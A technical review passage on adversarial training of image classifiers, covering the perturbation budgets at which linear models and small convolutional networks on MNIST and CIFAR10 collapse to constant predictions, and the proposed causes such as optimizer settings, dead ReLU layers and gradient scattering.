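Liu and colleagues had shown that large budgets favour a constant linear classifier, but they gave no threshold calculated from class means. Their Proposition 1 concerns the set of weights that classify an image correctly under every permitted attack. This set can shrink but not grow as ε increases, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every attack available with a smaller one.

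Their Theorem 1 concerns the loss. Take any set of weights W and consider all its multiples γW. For some W the best multiple is γ = 0, which means that no classifier in that direction beats a constant one. The theorem has two parts:

- As ε grows, the set of directions for which γ = 0 is best can only grow.
- Beyond some finite budget ε̄ this set contains every direction, so zero weights minimize the adversarial loss.

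The first part holds because, with K classes, the loss at γ = 0 is ln K at every budget, and the loss at any other multiple never falls as ε increases. So if no multiple of a direction has a loss below ln K at one budget, none does at any larger budget.

For the second part, Liu and colleagues consider an attack that favours a single wrong class m, the one whose weights differ most from those of the correct class y. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this attack raises the score of m relative to y by ε‖w_m − w_y‖₁. Once the score of m exceeds that of y by ln(K − 1), the loss is at least ln K. Solving for the budget gives the threshold printed in their appendix:

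ε̄ = [ ln(K − 1) − (w_m − w_y)·x ] / ‖w_m − w_y‖₁

This threshold depends on the weights. Suppose there are ten classes and that m and y have equal scores on the clean image. Then ε̄ is 2.197 divided by ‖w_m − w_y‖₁, which is 0.22 if the norm is 10 but 22 if the norm is 0.1. As the weights approach zero, ε̄ grows without limit. The printed argument therefore shows that for each set of weights there is a budget beyond which those weights are no better than a constant classifier. The theorem is the stronger statement that a single budget works for all weights. With two classes this difference disappears, because ln(K − 1) is zero and the size of the weights cancels out.

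The theorem is still true, and the lower bound from the ten-class derivation repairs its proof. For a single image and a model without biases, that bound is at least ln K when ε is at least the brightest pixel value. A budget of 1 is therefore enough for every MNIST image and every choice of weights. Averaging over a set with equally common digits lowers the required budget to half the largest spread between class means, which is at most 0.5. A NeurIPS reviewer who looked through Liu and colleagues' proofs reported no errors but asked for experiments with linear classifiers on synthetic data to check Theorem 1.

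### Thresholds in linear regression

In linear regression the model predicts a number instead of a class, and the loss is the squared error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that an ℓ∞ attack adds ε‖w‖₁ to the absolute error on every example, so the adversarial loss is the average of

( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁ )²

They prove that zero weights are optimal exactly when

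ε ≥ max |Σ xᵢ y| / Σ |y|

where the sums run over the training examples and the maximum over the input coordinates i. If half of the examples have y = +1 and half have y = −1, the right-hand side is half the largest difference between the class means, the same threshold as for the logistic loss. The two results agree because at zero weights every example has the same error, so each has an equal influence on the slope.

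Ribeiro and colleagues also compared adversarial training with Lasso on a data set of 442 diabetes patients and ten variables, and found that the weights changed in almost the same way as the budget or the penalty varied. The two methods can differ when the penalty is small. If a model has more parameters than examples, adversarial training can fit the training data exactly for every ε up to a positive threshold, while Lasso reaches an exact fit only in the limit of no penalty. For ℓ2 budgets, the natural comparison is ridge regression, which penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm. It shrinks the weights gradually, whereas adversarial training makes them exactly zero at a finite budget.

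How gradual the approach to zero is can be seen in Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, which derives the training dynamics of such a regression. The inputs are Gaussian, and in the simplest case they are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the target is an exact linear function of them. The best weights are then the true weights up to an ℓ2 budget of √(2/π), about 0.80, and exactly zero from √(π/2), about 1.25. Sabelli's formulas give these values in between:

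| ℓ2 budget | Best weights as a share of the true weights |
|---|---|
| 0.80 or less | 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 27% |
| 1.2 | 8% |
| 1.25 or more | 0% |

The upper threshold also follows from Ribeiro and colleagues' formula, with ℓ2 norms in place of ℓ∞ norms. The best solution is thus already almost constant at a budget of 1.2, below the exact threshold.

Sabelli also studied stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each random example, at a constant learning rate. In finite dimensions, the norm of the weights stays above zero once training settles down, even at budgets where the minimizer is exactly zero. The weights approach the minimizer only as the learning rate goes to zero. A trained linear model can therefore be nearly constant at a budget where the optimal one is exactly constant.

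In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) study a different quantity, the attack strength at which adversarial training stops resembling ordinary training. For linear regression with d input variables, n examples and an ℓ2 budget, they find that this change happens at a budget of order √(d/n). Far below that budget, the two kinds of training follow almost the same path. Far above it, the weights shrink to zero if d stays at least a fixed fraction of n. If d/n goes to zero instead, they prove only that the two sets of weights become statistically different.

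For neural networks, Xing and colleagues define the critical strength as the largest ε at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than the test loss of an ordinarily trained network. On MNIST, they measured it at 48/255 (0.19) for a small convolutional network with 128 units in its first fully connected layer, and at 26.1/255 (0.10) with 16 units. Adversarial training on MNIST can still succeed at the usual budget of 0.3, well above both values, so exceeding the critical strength does not imply collapse. Xing and colleagues describe it as a way to diagnose training, not a rule for choosing a budget.

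### A useful direction that survives any budget

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, presents an apparent counterexample, in which a linear classifier learns at arbitrarily large budgets. The data form two Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ, where every coordinate of μ is positive. The loss is linear: it is simply minus the margin. With an ℓ∞ budget, the average adversarial loss is

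Σ ( ε|wⱼ| − μⱼwⱼ )

over the coordinates j. If ε is below μⱼ, the loss keeps falling as wⱼ grows. If ε is above μⱼ, the minimum is at wⱼ = 0. Since μⱼ is half the distance between the class means, this is the same threshold as before.

The information survives in the way gradient descent moves around this minimum. With learning rate η, an average step changes a positive weight by η(μⱼ − ε), which is a small step down when ε is slightly above μⱼ. A negative weight changes by η(μⱼ + ε), which is a large step up. The weight therefore drifts down slowly, crosses zero and jumps back. For the upward and downward movements to balance, it must be positive for a fraction

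½ + μⱼ / (2ε)

of the steps. At ε = 1.5μⱼ this is five steps in six, as in an example that Hayes works through. At ε = 20μⱼ it is only 52.5%, but positive weights are still more common than negative ones.

A linear classifier without a bias predicts from the sign of w·x alone, so even tiny weights with the right signs classify clean data well. In one dimension, with μ and the standard deviation both equal to 1, Hayes obtained a clean accuracy of 84.06% at ε = 20, where the maximum possible is 84.13%. In 100 dimensions, clean accuracy was perfect at budgets up to 4μ. At 10μ, it was between 80% and 90% for the linear and cross-entropy losses, but swung between 0% and 100% during training with the hinge loss.

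The example is consistent with the threshold because the minimizer is still at zero. With the cross-entropy loss, the average weight oscillated around zero and the class probabilities stayed close to equal, so the model is near-constant even though its predicted labels are informative. The effect also depends on the data being symmetric about zero. Hayes shows that with the linear loss, gradient descent does not move the bias on average when the classes are equally common, so it cannot learn a boundary away from zero. MNIST pixels are never negative, which makes a bias much more important. The effect did not appear in a ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, which Hayes trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 127/255 and 255/255. Its clean accuracy never rose above 10%, the level of random guessing.

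### Pixel rounding and deep networks

In the binary-pixel model of Shaeiri and colleagues, a linear classifier can become constant at a budget where rounding the pixels still works. In the earlier example, each pixel matches its class's template with probability 0.8. Where the templates differ, the class means are 0.8 and 0.2, so the linear classifier becomes constant at a budget of 0.3, or 0.375 with clipping, whereas rounding works up to 0.5.

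Suppose a linear classifier gives one such pixel a weight of 1 and places the boundary at 0.5, and the attack uses ε = 0.4 with clipping. On the 80% of images where the pixel matches, the attack reduces the margin from 0.5 to 0.1. On the other 20%, the margin is already −0.5, and clipping prevents the attack from reducing it further. The average margin is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.02, and the average loss is 0.710, compared with 0.693 for a constant classifier. No other positive weight does better than a constant classifier either.

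This linear classifier nevertheless has a robust accuracy of 80%, while the constant one has 50%. The constant classifier has a lower logistic loss because the linear classifier's small margins on correctly classified images do not make up for its larger negative margins on the misclassified ones. Rounding restores the margins on the correctly classified images to 0.5 and raises the average margin to 0.3. With a suitable weight, the adversarial loss then falls to 0.500. A linear classifier cannot restore these margins because doing so requires a response that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between.

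The ReLU ramp from the previous section has this shape, so the linear threshold does not limit a network that contains the ramp. The proof does not carry over either, because the loss is no longer convex in the weights, as Liu and colleagues point out. In a two-layer network, the output depends on products of first-layer and second-layer weights. When all the weights and biases are zero, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on these products at any budget, including ε = 0, so we cannot tell from the slope at zero whether much better weights exist elsewhere.

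The linear calculation may still help to explain why training has difficulty finding those weights. Suppose the hidden layer applies the same ramp to the pixel, with an adjustable c in place of ε. At c = 0 the pixel passes through unchanged, and at c = 0.4 the ramp undoes the whole attack at ε = 0.4. The average margin per unit of output weight is

0.08 / (1 − 2c) − 0.1

which is negative until c reaches 0.1. Below that value, increasing the output weight from zero raises the adversarial loss, although the best network of this form reaches 0.500. If the output weight is zero, no gradient reaches the hidden layer to increase c. A network that begins with a nearly linear response can therefore remain near a constant output even though its architecture can represent a robust classifier.

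## Budget sweeps on MNIST and where training failed

The single-pixel example shows how a network could stay near a constant output at a budget where much better weights exist. To find out when this happens in practice, researchers train a network from random weights at each of several budgets. These budget sweeps have given conflicting results on MNIST. Two groups found that training fails somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4, but a third successfully trained a network of about the same size at 0.4.

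### Network size at a budget of 0.3

Mądry and colleagues kept the budget at 0.3 and varied the size of the network. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. The first had 2 filters and the second had 4. Each was followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. After the second pooling step came a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the numbers of filters and units until they reached sixteen times the original, or 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, as in the full-size network described earlier.

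Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could become accurate classifiers with ordinary training. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports that, with ordinary training, a network with the same numbers of filters and units as the smallest of these reached about 97% accuracy, and a network half that size reached about 95%. Recognizing clean digits therefore requires very little capacity (the range of functions a network can represent).

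Mądry and colleagues show the effect of network size on MNIST only as curves. Their table of exact figures is for CIFAR10, where they compared a ResNet with a version ten times wider at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table's last column gives the final loss on the kind of images used in training.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Final training loss |
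|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Neither CIFAR10 network collapsed. Extra width barely changed the loss in ordinary training but lowered the loss in PGD training about fiftyfold, which supports the view that fitting attacked images takes a larger network than fitting clean ones. However, accuracy under PGD on the test images rose by only two percentage points, so most of the improvement was a closer fit to the training images.

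The first version of the paper, from June 2017, describes a slightly different MNIST experiment, with a budget of 0.1 and only 8 units in the smallest network's fully connected layer. Mądry and colleagues write there that small networks failed to converge under PGD training and performed poorly, but they do not say that the networks predicted a fixed class. A small enough network may therefore have trouble even at a third of the usual budget.

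Mądry and colleagues attribute the failures to limited capacity, arguing that a small network has to give up accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, draws the same conclusion from their results and calls PGD training useless for low-capacity models. If this explanation is right, A_model is close to 2.301. But the experiment measured only A_trained, so training may have failed to find good weights that the network could have had.

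The trained full-size network gives some reason to doubt the capacity explanation. Mądry and colleagues inspected its weights and found that it used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes ReLU(αx − β) from one pixel value x, so it outputs zero when x is below β/α. A network with four first-layer filters has room for all three. But the later layers also matter. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

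### Failure between 0.3 and 0.4

A network trained at 0.3 offers little protection at larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues saw its accuracy drop sharply just beyond 0.3, possibly because its thresholds are tuned to that exact value. Shaeiri and colleagues report 91% accuracy for such a network at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4. Robustness at 0.4 therefore requires training at a larger budget.

Sharma and Chen tried this with the full-size network at ten budgets. They used the same PGD attack for training and testing, with 40 steps of size 2ε/40.

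| Training and test budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Percentage points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% | 3.85 |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% | 6.35 |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% | 7.02 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 (same result each time) | 11.35% | 11.35% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10.28% | 10.28% | 0 |

Training fails abruptly as the perturbation budget increases. Robust accuracy falls by about four percentage points between budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, then by eighty at the next budget.

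The accuracy of all seven failed networks matches that of a constant classifier to the last digit. It equals the share of ones in the test set or, at 0.7, the share of sevens. Sharma and Chen do not list the predicted labels, but networks that still used the image would be very unlikely to match these shares exactly in all seven cases. Some may still have been near-constant rather than constant, since accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

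No classifier can do better at budgets of 0.5 and above, so most of these failures are not evidence about training. Only the run at 0.4 failed where success was possible, and Sharma and Chen report a single result for it. They tested budgets 0.1 apart, so this recipe could start to fail anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4.

Sharma and Chen concluded that this network cannot be trained successfully against PGD at perturbation budgets above 0.3. They found this understandable because such large changes are clearly visible. But whether people can see a change does not directly affect whether a network can learn to undo it, and a loss close to zero is still possible on the MNIST images at 0.4.

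A sweep by Shaeiri and colleagues narrows the range, though for a different training recipe. They trained a convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial for 30 epochs in batches of 128, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. At a budget of 0.4, PGD took 20 steps of 0.05. Training reduced the adversarial loss on the training images at smaller budgets but no longer did so above about 0.35. They later started another experiment from a network trained at 0.35, so training at that budget must have worked.

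They plot the loss for the failed runs but give no accuracies. The loss plot is weaker evidence of a constant classifier than Sharma and Chen's matching scores.

### Changes that did not help

Shaeiri and colleagues then tried to make training work at 0.4 by changing parts of the recipe:

- **Initial weights:** they used Glorot initialization, which sets the scale of the random weights according to the size of each layer.
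- **Optimizer:** they tried Adam and stochastic gradient descent, the latter with and without momentum, at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.
- **Batch size:** they tried seven sizes from 16 to 10,000 images.
- **Architecture:** they trained a ResNet-18 with different optimizer settings.
- **Attack:** they varied the step settings of PGD.

None of these changes produced a robust network, and starting from weights trained on clean digits did not help either. Shaeiri and colleagues concluded that training at a perturbation budget of 0.4 does not seem feasible from random weights.

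The failure of ResNet-18 is strong evidence that the problem was not simply a lack of capacity, since this network is much deeper than the ones that learn at 0.3. The failure with batches of 10,000 could simply mean that training was too short, since there are only 6 weight updates per epoch and 180 in 30 epochs. But training also failed with batches of 16, which give 112,500 updates in 30 epochs, so too few updates are unlikely to explain the failures as a whole.

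In most trials, Shaeiri and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so they could have missed changes that work only in combination, such as a smaller learning rate with longer training. They also tried no learning rate below 0.001.

Training with FGSM did lower the loss at a budget of 0.4, but the resulting network suffered from gradient masking. A weak training attack can thus prevent collapse without making the network robust. In the transfer experiments of Mądry and colleagues, which used a budget of 0.3, the full-size FGSM-trained network scored 92.9% on clean digits, 99.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. With twice as many filters, it scored 96.4%, 99.4% and 0.0%.

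### A network that learned at 0.4

Liu and colleagues successfully trained a network from random weights at a constant budget of 0.4. Their LeNet, a small convolutional network, had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, as did the full-size network that failed in Sharma and Chen's experiments. They trained it for 100 epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. The training attack used 50 PGD steps of size 0.01.

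They then tested it with several attacks at the same budget. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the error over several runs.

| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.56% ± 0.17 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8.58% ± 0.89 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.86% ± 1.43 |
| AutoPGD, difference between output scores | 14.70% ± 1.36 |
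| AutoPGD, cross-entropy loss | 15.18% ± 1.55 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 steps | 19.58% ± 0.45 |

A constant classifier has an error of at least 88.65%, so these networks had not collapsed. The standard deviations are also too small for any single run to have collapsed. If one run in five had produced a constant classifier, the average error under 50-step PGD would have been about 25%.

Errors rise steadily as the attacks get stronger. Square Attack caused more errors than any of the gradient-based attacks, which suggests some gradient masking, since an attack without access to gradients should normally do worse. The robust accuracy of 91% under the standard attack is therefore too high. Still, about 80% of the test images were classified correctly under the strongest attack in the table, seven times the constant classifier's score.

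This result contradicts the general conclusion of Shaeiri and colleagues about random weights. It also shows that a network with these layer widths can represent a useful robust classifier at 0.4, so a shortage of filters or units is unlikely to explain Sharma and Chen's failure at that budget.

Liu and colleagues found that training at a constant budget of 0.4 did not converge for narrower versions of the LeNet with width factors w = 2 and w = 4. A network with factor w has 2w and 4w filters and 64w units. The smallest network of Mądry and colleagues corresponds to w = 1 and the full-size one to w = 16. The number of weights leading into the fully connected layer grows with the square of w, so the networks that failed are much smaller than the full-size one. They have about 50,000 and 200,000 such weights, compared with about 3.2 million at w = 16.

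Liu and colleagues got competitive results from the same narrow networks by raising the budget gradually during training, which is evidence against limited capacity as the explanation for these failures. They suspect that narrow networks fail because they are more likely to develop dead layers.

The finding is also relevant to the networks that came to predict a fixed class at 0.3. A network that resists every attack up to 0.4 also resists every attack up to 0.3, so the widths w = 2 and w = 4 should be large enough at the smaller budget. The smallest network, with w = 1, could still be too small. The comparison is also inexact because the architectures differ. Liu and colleagues list no pooling layers for their LeNet, so its convolutional layers must shrink the image.

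### Comparing the recipes

The four experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Network | Optimizer and learning rate | PGD steps in training | Where training failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2 and 4 filters, 64 units, then doubled up to 16 times that size | Not stated | 40 of 0.01 for the full-size network | Small networks at 0.3 |
| Sharma and Chen | 32 and 64 filters, 1,024 units | Not stated | 40 of 0.02 at ε = 0.4 | Between 0.3 and 0.4 |
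| Shaeiri and colleagues | Convolutional network from a tutorial | Adam, 0.001 | 20 of 0.05 at ε = 0.4 | Above about 0.35 |
| Liu and colleagues, w = 16 | 32 and 64 filters, 1,024 units | Adam, 0.0001 | 50 of 0.01 at ε = 0.4 | No failure at 0.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, w = 2 and 4 | 4 and 8 filters, 128 units; 8 and 16 filters, 256 units | Adam, 0.0001 | 50 of 0.01 at ε = 0.4 | At 0.4 |

The learning rate is the best-supported explanation for why Shaeiri and colleagues and Liu and colleagues got different results. The lowest Adam rate that Shaeiri and colleagues tried was ten times the rate that worked for Liu and colleagues' LeNet. Liu and colleagues also trained the LeNet at a constant budget of 0.4 with higher learning rates, raising the rate from zero over the first ten epochs. They ran each setting five times, and with final rates of 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs performed well while others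 failed to converge. The LeNet therefore trains unreliably at the rate Shaeiri and colleagues used, even when the rate is raised gradually.

Shaeiri and colleagues tried stochastic gradient descent at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, but those rates are not comparable with Adam's, because Adam rescales every gradient before using it. Sharma and Chen do not state their learning rate, so we cannot check whether it explains why their training failed.

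The training attacks differ in how far they can move a pixel. At a budget of 0.4, the steps add up to 0.8 for Sharma and Chen, 1.0 for Shaeiri and colleagues and 0.5 for Liu and colleagues. A pixel's full allowed interval is 0.8 wide, so the attack Liu and colleagues used on the LeNet could not always cross it. The attack could still cross the interval for black and white pixels, which make up over 80% of an average image, because clipping narrows it to 0 to 0.4 for black pixels and 0.6 to 1 for white ones.

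Two other results suggest that the attack is not the main explanation. Sharma and Chen's network learned well at 0.3 with an attack that could cross the whole interval, and Shaeiri and colleagues found no PGD settings that worked at 0.4. A somewhat weaker attack might still help a network through early training, but none of the four experiments isolates that effect.

The studies also differ in smaller ways. Liu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, more than three times as long as Shaeiri and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to 0.001, while Shaeiri and colleagues mention no weight decay for their MNIST runs. Pooling could also matter, because it is the only known architectural difference between the LeNet and Sharma and Chen's network.

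Chance may also have affected the result. Liu and colleagues found that the same recipe can succeed in one run and fail in another, so Sharma and Chen's single failure at 0.4 does not prove that their recipe always fails there. For such recipes, successful runs probably become rarer over a range of budgets instead of stopping at a single one. Locating that range would take several runs at each budget, each starting from different random weights.

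A sweep finds the budget at which one training setup fails, and that budget can change with the network's width or the learning rate. The sweep does not identify the cause, because accuracy can stick at 11.35% whether the images, the model class or the optimizer is responsible. The optimizer is currently the best-supported explanation, and training Sharma and Chen's network at a budget of 0.4 with several learning rates and nothing else changed would test it directly.

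## What happens inside a network that stays constant

Budget sweeps suggest that the optimizer is the likely cause of collapse at 0.4, but they show only how a run ends. Liu and colleagues therefore examined the first and last 500 updates on MNIST and the first and last 2,000 on CIFAR10. They tracked the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, the training error under attack, and the distance of the weights from their starting values. Large budgets made the gradients larger at the end of training but smaller at the start, and the small early gradients are the ones that matter for collapse.

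### Small gradients in the first updates

On both data sets, the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly at larger budgets, and the training error took longer to fall. Liu and colleagues call the region around the starting weights a plateau, because all the weights in it perform about equally badly. They show the effect only as curves.

The MNIST curves appear to come from runs in which the network learned, because Liu and colleagues' standard setup was the wide LeNet that learned at a constant budget of 0.4. The curves therefore show a delay that a network can overcome. In a collapsed run, the same delay may never end, but they do not show these measurements for a run that failed.

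Small gradients also affect the two optimizers differently. The CIFAR10 network used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where smaller gradients directly produce smaller steps. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a small, steady gradient still gives a full step. At the LeNet's learning rate of 0.0001, a weight whose gradient kept the same sign would move about 0.05 in 500 updates. The slow movement on MNIST therefore suggests that the gradients kept changing sign and the steps partly cancelled. Comparing the directions of successive gradients would test this.

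An untrained network can also lower its adversarial loss by making its output depend less on the image. Liu and colleagues found an average MNIST loss of 2.303 without an attack and 2.343 at ε = 0.4 across ten random settings of the weights. The best constant classifier has a loss of 2.301 in both cases. Reducing the network's dependence on the image can therefore lower its loss under attack by about 0.04, but may also weaken the random features that useful ones would develop from. This cannot fully explain the collapse, because the loss was already 2.341 at ε = 0.1, where training works well.

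Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, provide a theoretical model in which early learning slows as the budget grows. They mainly study networks that learn from the outputs of a robust teacher network, but their analysis also covers the growth of useful features. Each learnable image contains one feature of strength α, which the attack reduces to α − ε. The network has two layers and cubic units, so a weight w on this feature contributes

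( w(α − ε) )³

to the output. The gradient of this term with respect to w is 3w²(α − ε)³, and Lee and Chung's lower bound on early growth contains the same factor (α − ε)³. For a rough comparison with MNIST, set α = 0.5, the distance of a black or white pixel from mid-grey. The factor is then 0.008 at ε = 0.3 and 0.001 at ε = 0.4, so the weight grows eight times more slowly. With ReLU units the factor would be α − ε, and growth would only halve.

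In this model, growth continues as long as ε is below α, so the model describes a long delay rather than a permanent stall. One reason growth continues is that the feature always indicates the correct class. In the earlier single-pixel example, the pixel was misleading on 20% of the images, and giving it a small weight increased the adversarial loss.

A similar delay occurs when the perturbation acts on the weights instead of the image. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks to tolerate such changes and reports that gradients were consistently smallest in the early epochs.

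### How a layer dies

Liu and colleagues describe how a network can become stuck permanently. A ReLU unit is dead if the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is negative for every training image under every permitted attack. The attacker cannot exploit it, because its output is always zero, so adversarial training implicitly favours dead units. A whole layer can die as follows:

1. A unit's response to the attack does more harm than its response to the digit does good, so training lowers its weights or bias.
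2. Its sum becomes negative for every attacked training image. A ReLU is flat there, so the unit's own weights receive no gradient and the unit cannot recover.
3. Once this has happened to every unit in the layer, no gradient passes through it to earlier layers.
4. Later layers receive the same zeros for every image, so they can learn only one output.

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a network dead if it has even one such layer.

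The final layer's biases can still change, and they determine which digit the network predicts. With cross-entropy loss, the average gradient on the bias for digit k is pₖ − πₖ, the predicted probability minus the digit's frequency. If every probability starts at 0.1, the gradient is about −0.012 for ones, the most common digit, and +0.010 for fives, the rarest. Gradient descent raises the bias for "1" and lowers the bias for "5" until the network becomes the best constant classifier, which always predicts "1".

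Narrow layers are more likely to die completely because fewer units have to die. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) proves that in a fully connected ReLU network with random symmetric weights and biases, the output for any given nonzero input equals the final bias with probability (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the width of the last hidden layer. With 64 units, as in the smallest network of Mądry and colleagues, this probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If the same reasoning holds approximately for convolutional networks, the MNIST networks almost never start out dead, and any dead layer must develop during training.

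The most vulnerable layer is probably the first convolutional one, which has only 4 filters in the LeNet with w = 2. If training killed each filter independently with probability 0.9, the whole layer would die in 66% of networks with 4 filters, 43% with 8 and 3% with 32. That probability is close to the share of first-layer filters that went unused in the full-size network of Mądry and colleagues. Real filters are not independent, because losing one makes the others more valuable, but the example shows how strongly width could matter.

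This explanation fits the failures of the narrow LeNets at a constant budget of 0.4, although Liu and colleagues give no counts of dead units. It is less convincing for Sharma and Chen's network, which had 32 and 64 filters. The first-layer gradients could distinguish a dead network from a stalled one, since they are exactly zero in a dead network but only small in a stalled one. Lowering the budget might also restart a stalled network, but it would not restart a dead one, because a layer that outputs zero under every attack up to 0.4 also outputs zero under weaker attacks.

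An attack can also make a model's output constant when the model has no ReLU units. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies a model with two weights, u and v, that outputs v(u + z) for an input z. Its only training example has input 0 and target 0. In the paper's runs without an attack, gradient descent ends with u = 0 and v nonzero, so the output still depends on z. With an attack, v shrinks to zero and the output becomes constant. The gradient on u shrinks with v², so u stops changing too. A constant output is correct here because the example contains nothing else to learn, but the same feedback could hinder a network that does have something to learn.

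### Jumps in the worst perturbation

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so a tiny change in them can move it from one end of the permitted range to the other. The gradient then changes abruptly, which Liu and colleagues call gradient scattering. They illustrate it with a single input x = 1, a single weight θ and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the adversarial loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ increases through 0.

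Liu and colleagues plot this loss for ε = 0.6 and ε = 1.2. At 0.6 the slopes on either side of the kink at θ = 0 are 0.2 and 0.8. This jump can scatter gradients, but gradient descent can still pass through zero to negative values of θ, which fit the example better. At 1.2 the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions from zero and the constant classifier θ = 0 is the best solution.

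Their Proposition 2 limits the size of such jumps in general. It assumes a smooth loss, with constants L_θθ and L_θx for how fast the weight gradient can change as the weights and the input change. For any two settings of the weights,

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

The first term on the right goes to zero as the two weight settings approach each other, but 2ε L_θx does not. Both worst-case images lie within ε of the original, so they can be up to 2ε apart however close the weights are. In the one-weight example, L_θx is ½ at θ = 0, so the bound permits a jump of ε, which is exactly the size of the jump that occurs. The adversarial loss itself remains continuous. ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness assumption, but Liu and colleagues show that the bound extends to them with two added constants for the kinks in the network and the same 2ε term.

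In recent theoretical work, Sabelli shows that these kinks can disturb training even in linear regression. With an ℓ2 budget, the attack adds a term to the gradient that points in the direction of the weights. This term does not shrink just because the weights do, and its direction is undefined when the weights are zero. As a result, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the best solution, even in a noiseless problem where ordinary least squares has such a rate.

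Feng and Paudice prove a similar result for linear classification with an ℓ∞ budget. They construct a single training example with one strong input and many weak ones, each smaller than the budget. The weights on the weak inputs keep crossing zero, and the adversarial loss rises infinitely often at any constant learning rate. For any number of steps chosen in advance, they also construct an example whose loss is still above a fixed positive value after those steps. These results explain unsteady progress better than collapse. The fixed value in the proof is ln(1 + ε/192), only about 0.002 at ε = 0.4, while a constant two-class classifier has a loss of 0.693. The theory also assumes that a robust linear solution exists, and the weights eventually approach its direction.

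### Large gradients and sharp curvature late in training

Liu and colleagues found larger gradients at larger budgets in the last 500 MNIST updates, the reverse of the pattern early in training. On CIFAR10, gradients were almost zero at the end of ordinary training but not at the end of adversarial training, so the adversarially trained weights kept moving around a solution instead of settling.

Their Theorem 2 states that, in long runs of stochastic gradient descent, the probability that the gradient exceeds γεL_θx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for γ of at least 2. The last step of the proof contains an algebra error. The correct bound is 4/(γ − 2)², which at γ = 10 is 6.3% rather than 4.8%. The theorem allows large gradients late in training but does not prove that they occur, so the measurements are the stronger evidence.

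Liu and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss around trained networks by estimating the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. A large eigenvalue means that the gradient changes quickly in some direction. On both data sets the eigenvalues grew with the budget, even after the team adjusted for the typical size of the loss.

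To test whether the worst perturbations change abruptly, one experiment moved the trained weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the resulting attacks. The two attacks remained very similar along a random direction, but along the direction of sharpest curvature they soon differed greatly and robust accuracy fell. This is direct evidence of gradient scattering in trained networks.

Curvature can fall during adversarial training. Feng and Paudice trained several kinds of network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using gradient descent on all the images at once and budgets of 2/255 to 4/255. During adversarial training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian first rose and then oscillated with a downward trend. In ordinary training, it usually rose and then stayed near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Like Liu and colleagues, they held the attacked images fixed when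 computing the Hessian, because including the attack's dependence on the weights would take too much computation. The eigenvalues therefore do not reflect the jumps in the attack itself.

These late problems affect networks that have already learned something, so they may lower final accuracy but cannot explain a loss that stays at 2.30 throughout training. Scattering could still contribute to the early stall, because the kink in the one-weight example lies exactly at the constant classifier. If the attack keeps reversing there, the gradients would change sign often, which would also explain the slow movement under Adam.

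### The loss along a straight line between weights

Shaeiri and colleagues tried to show what separates a random network from a good solution. They drew a straight line from the initial weights θ₀ to the final weights θ₁ and computed the adversarial loss at 200 points on it,

θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁, with a between 0 and 1

using one batch of 512 training images. They plotted this curve for ordinary training and for budgets of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It was convex for small budgets and became non-convex as the budget grew. They concluded that gradient-based training may have difficulty reaching low-loss weights from a random start.

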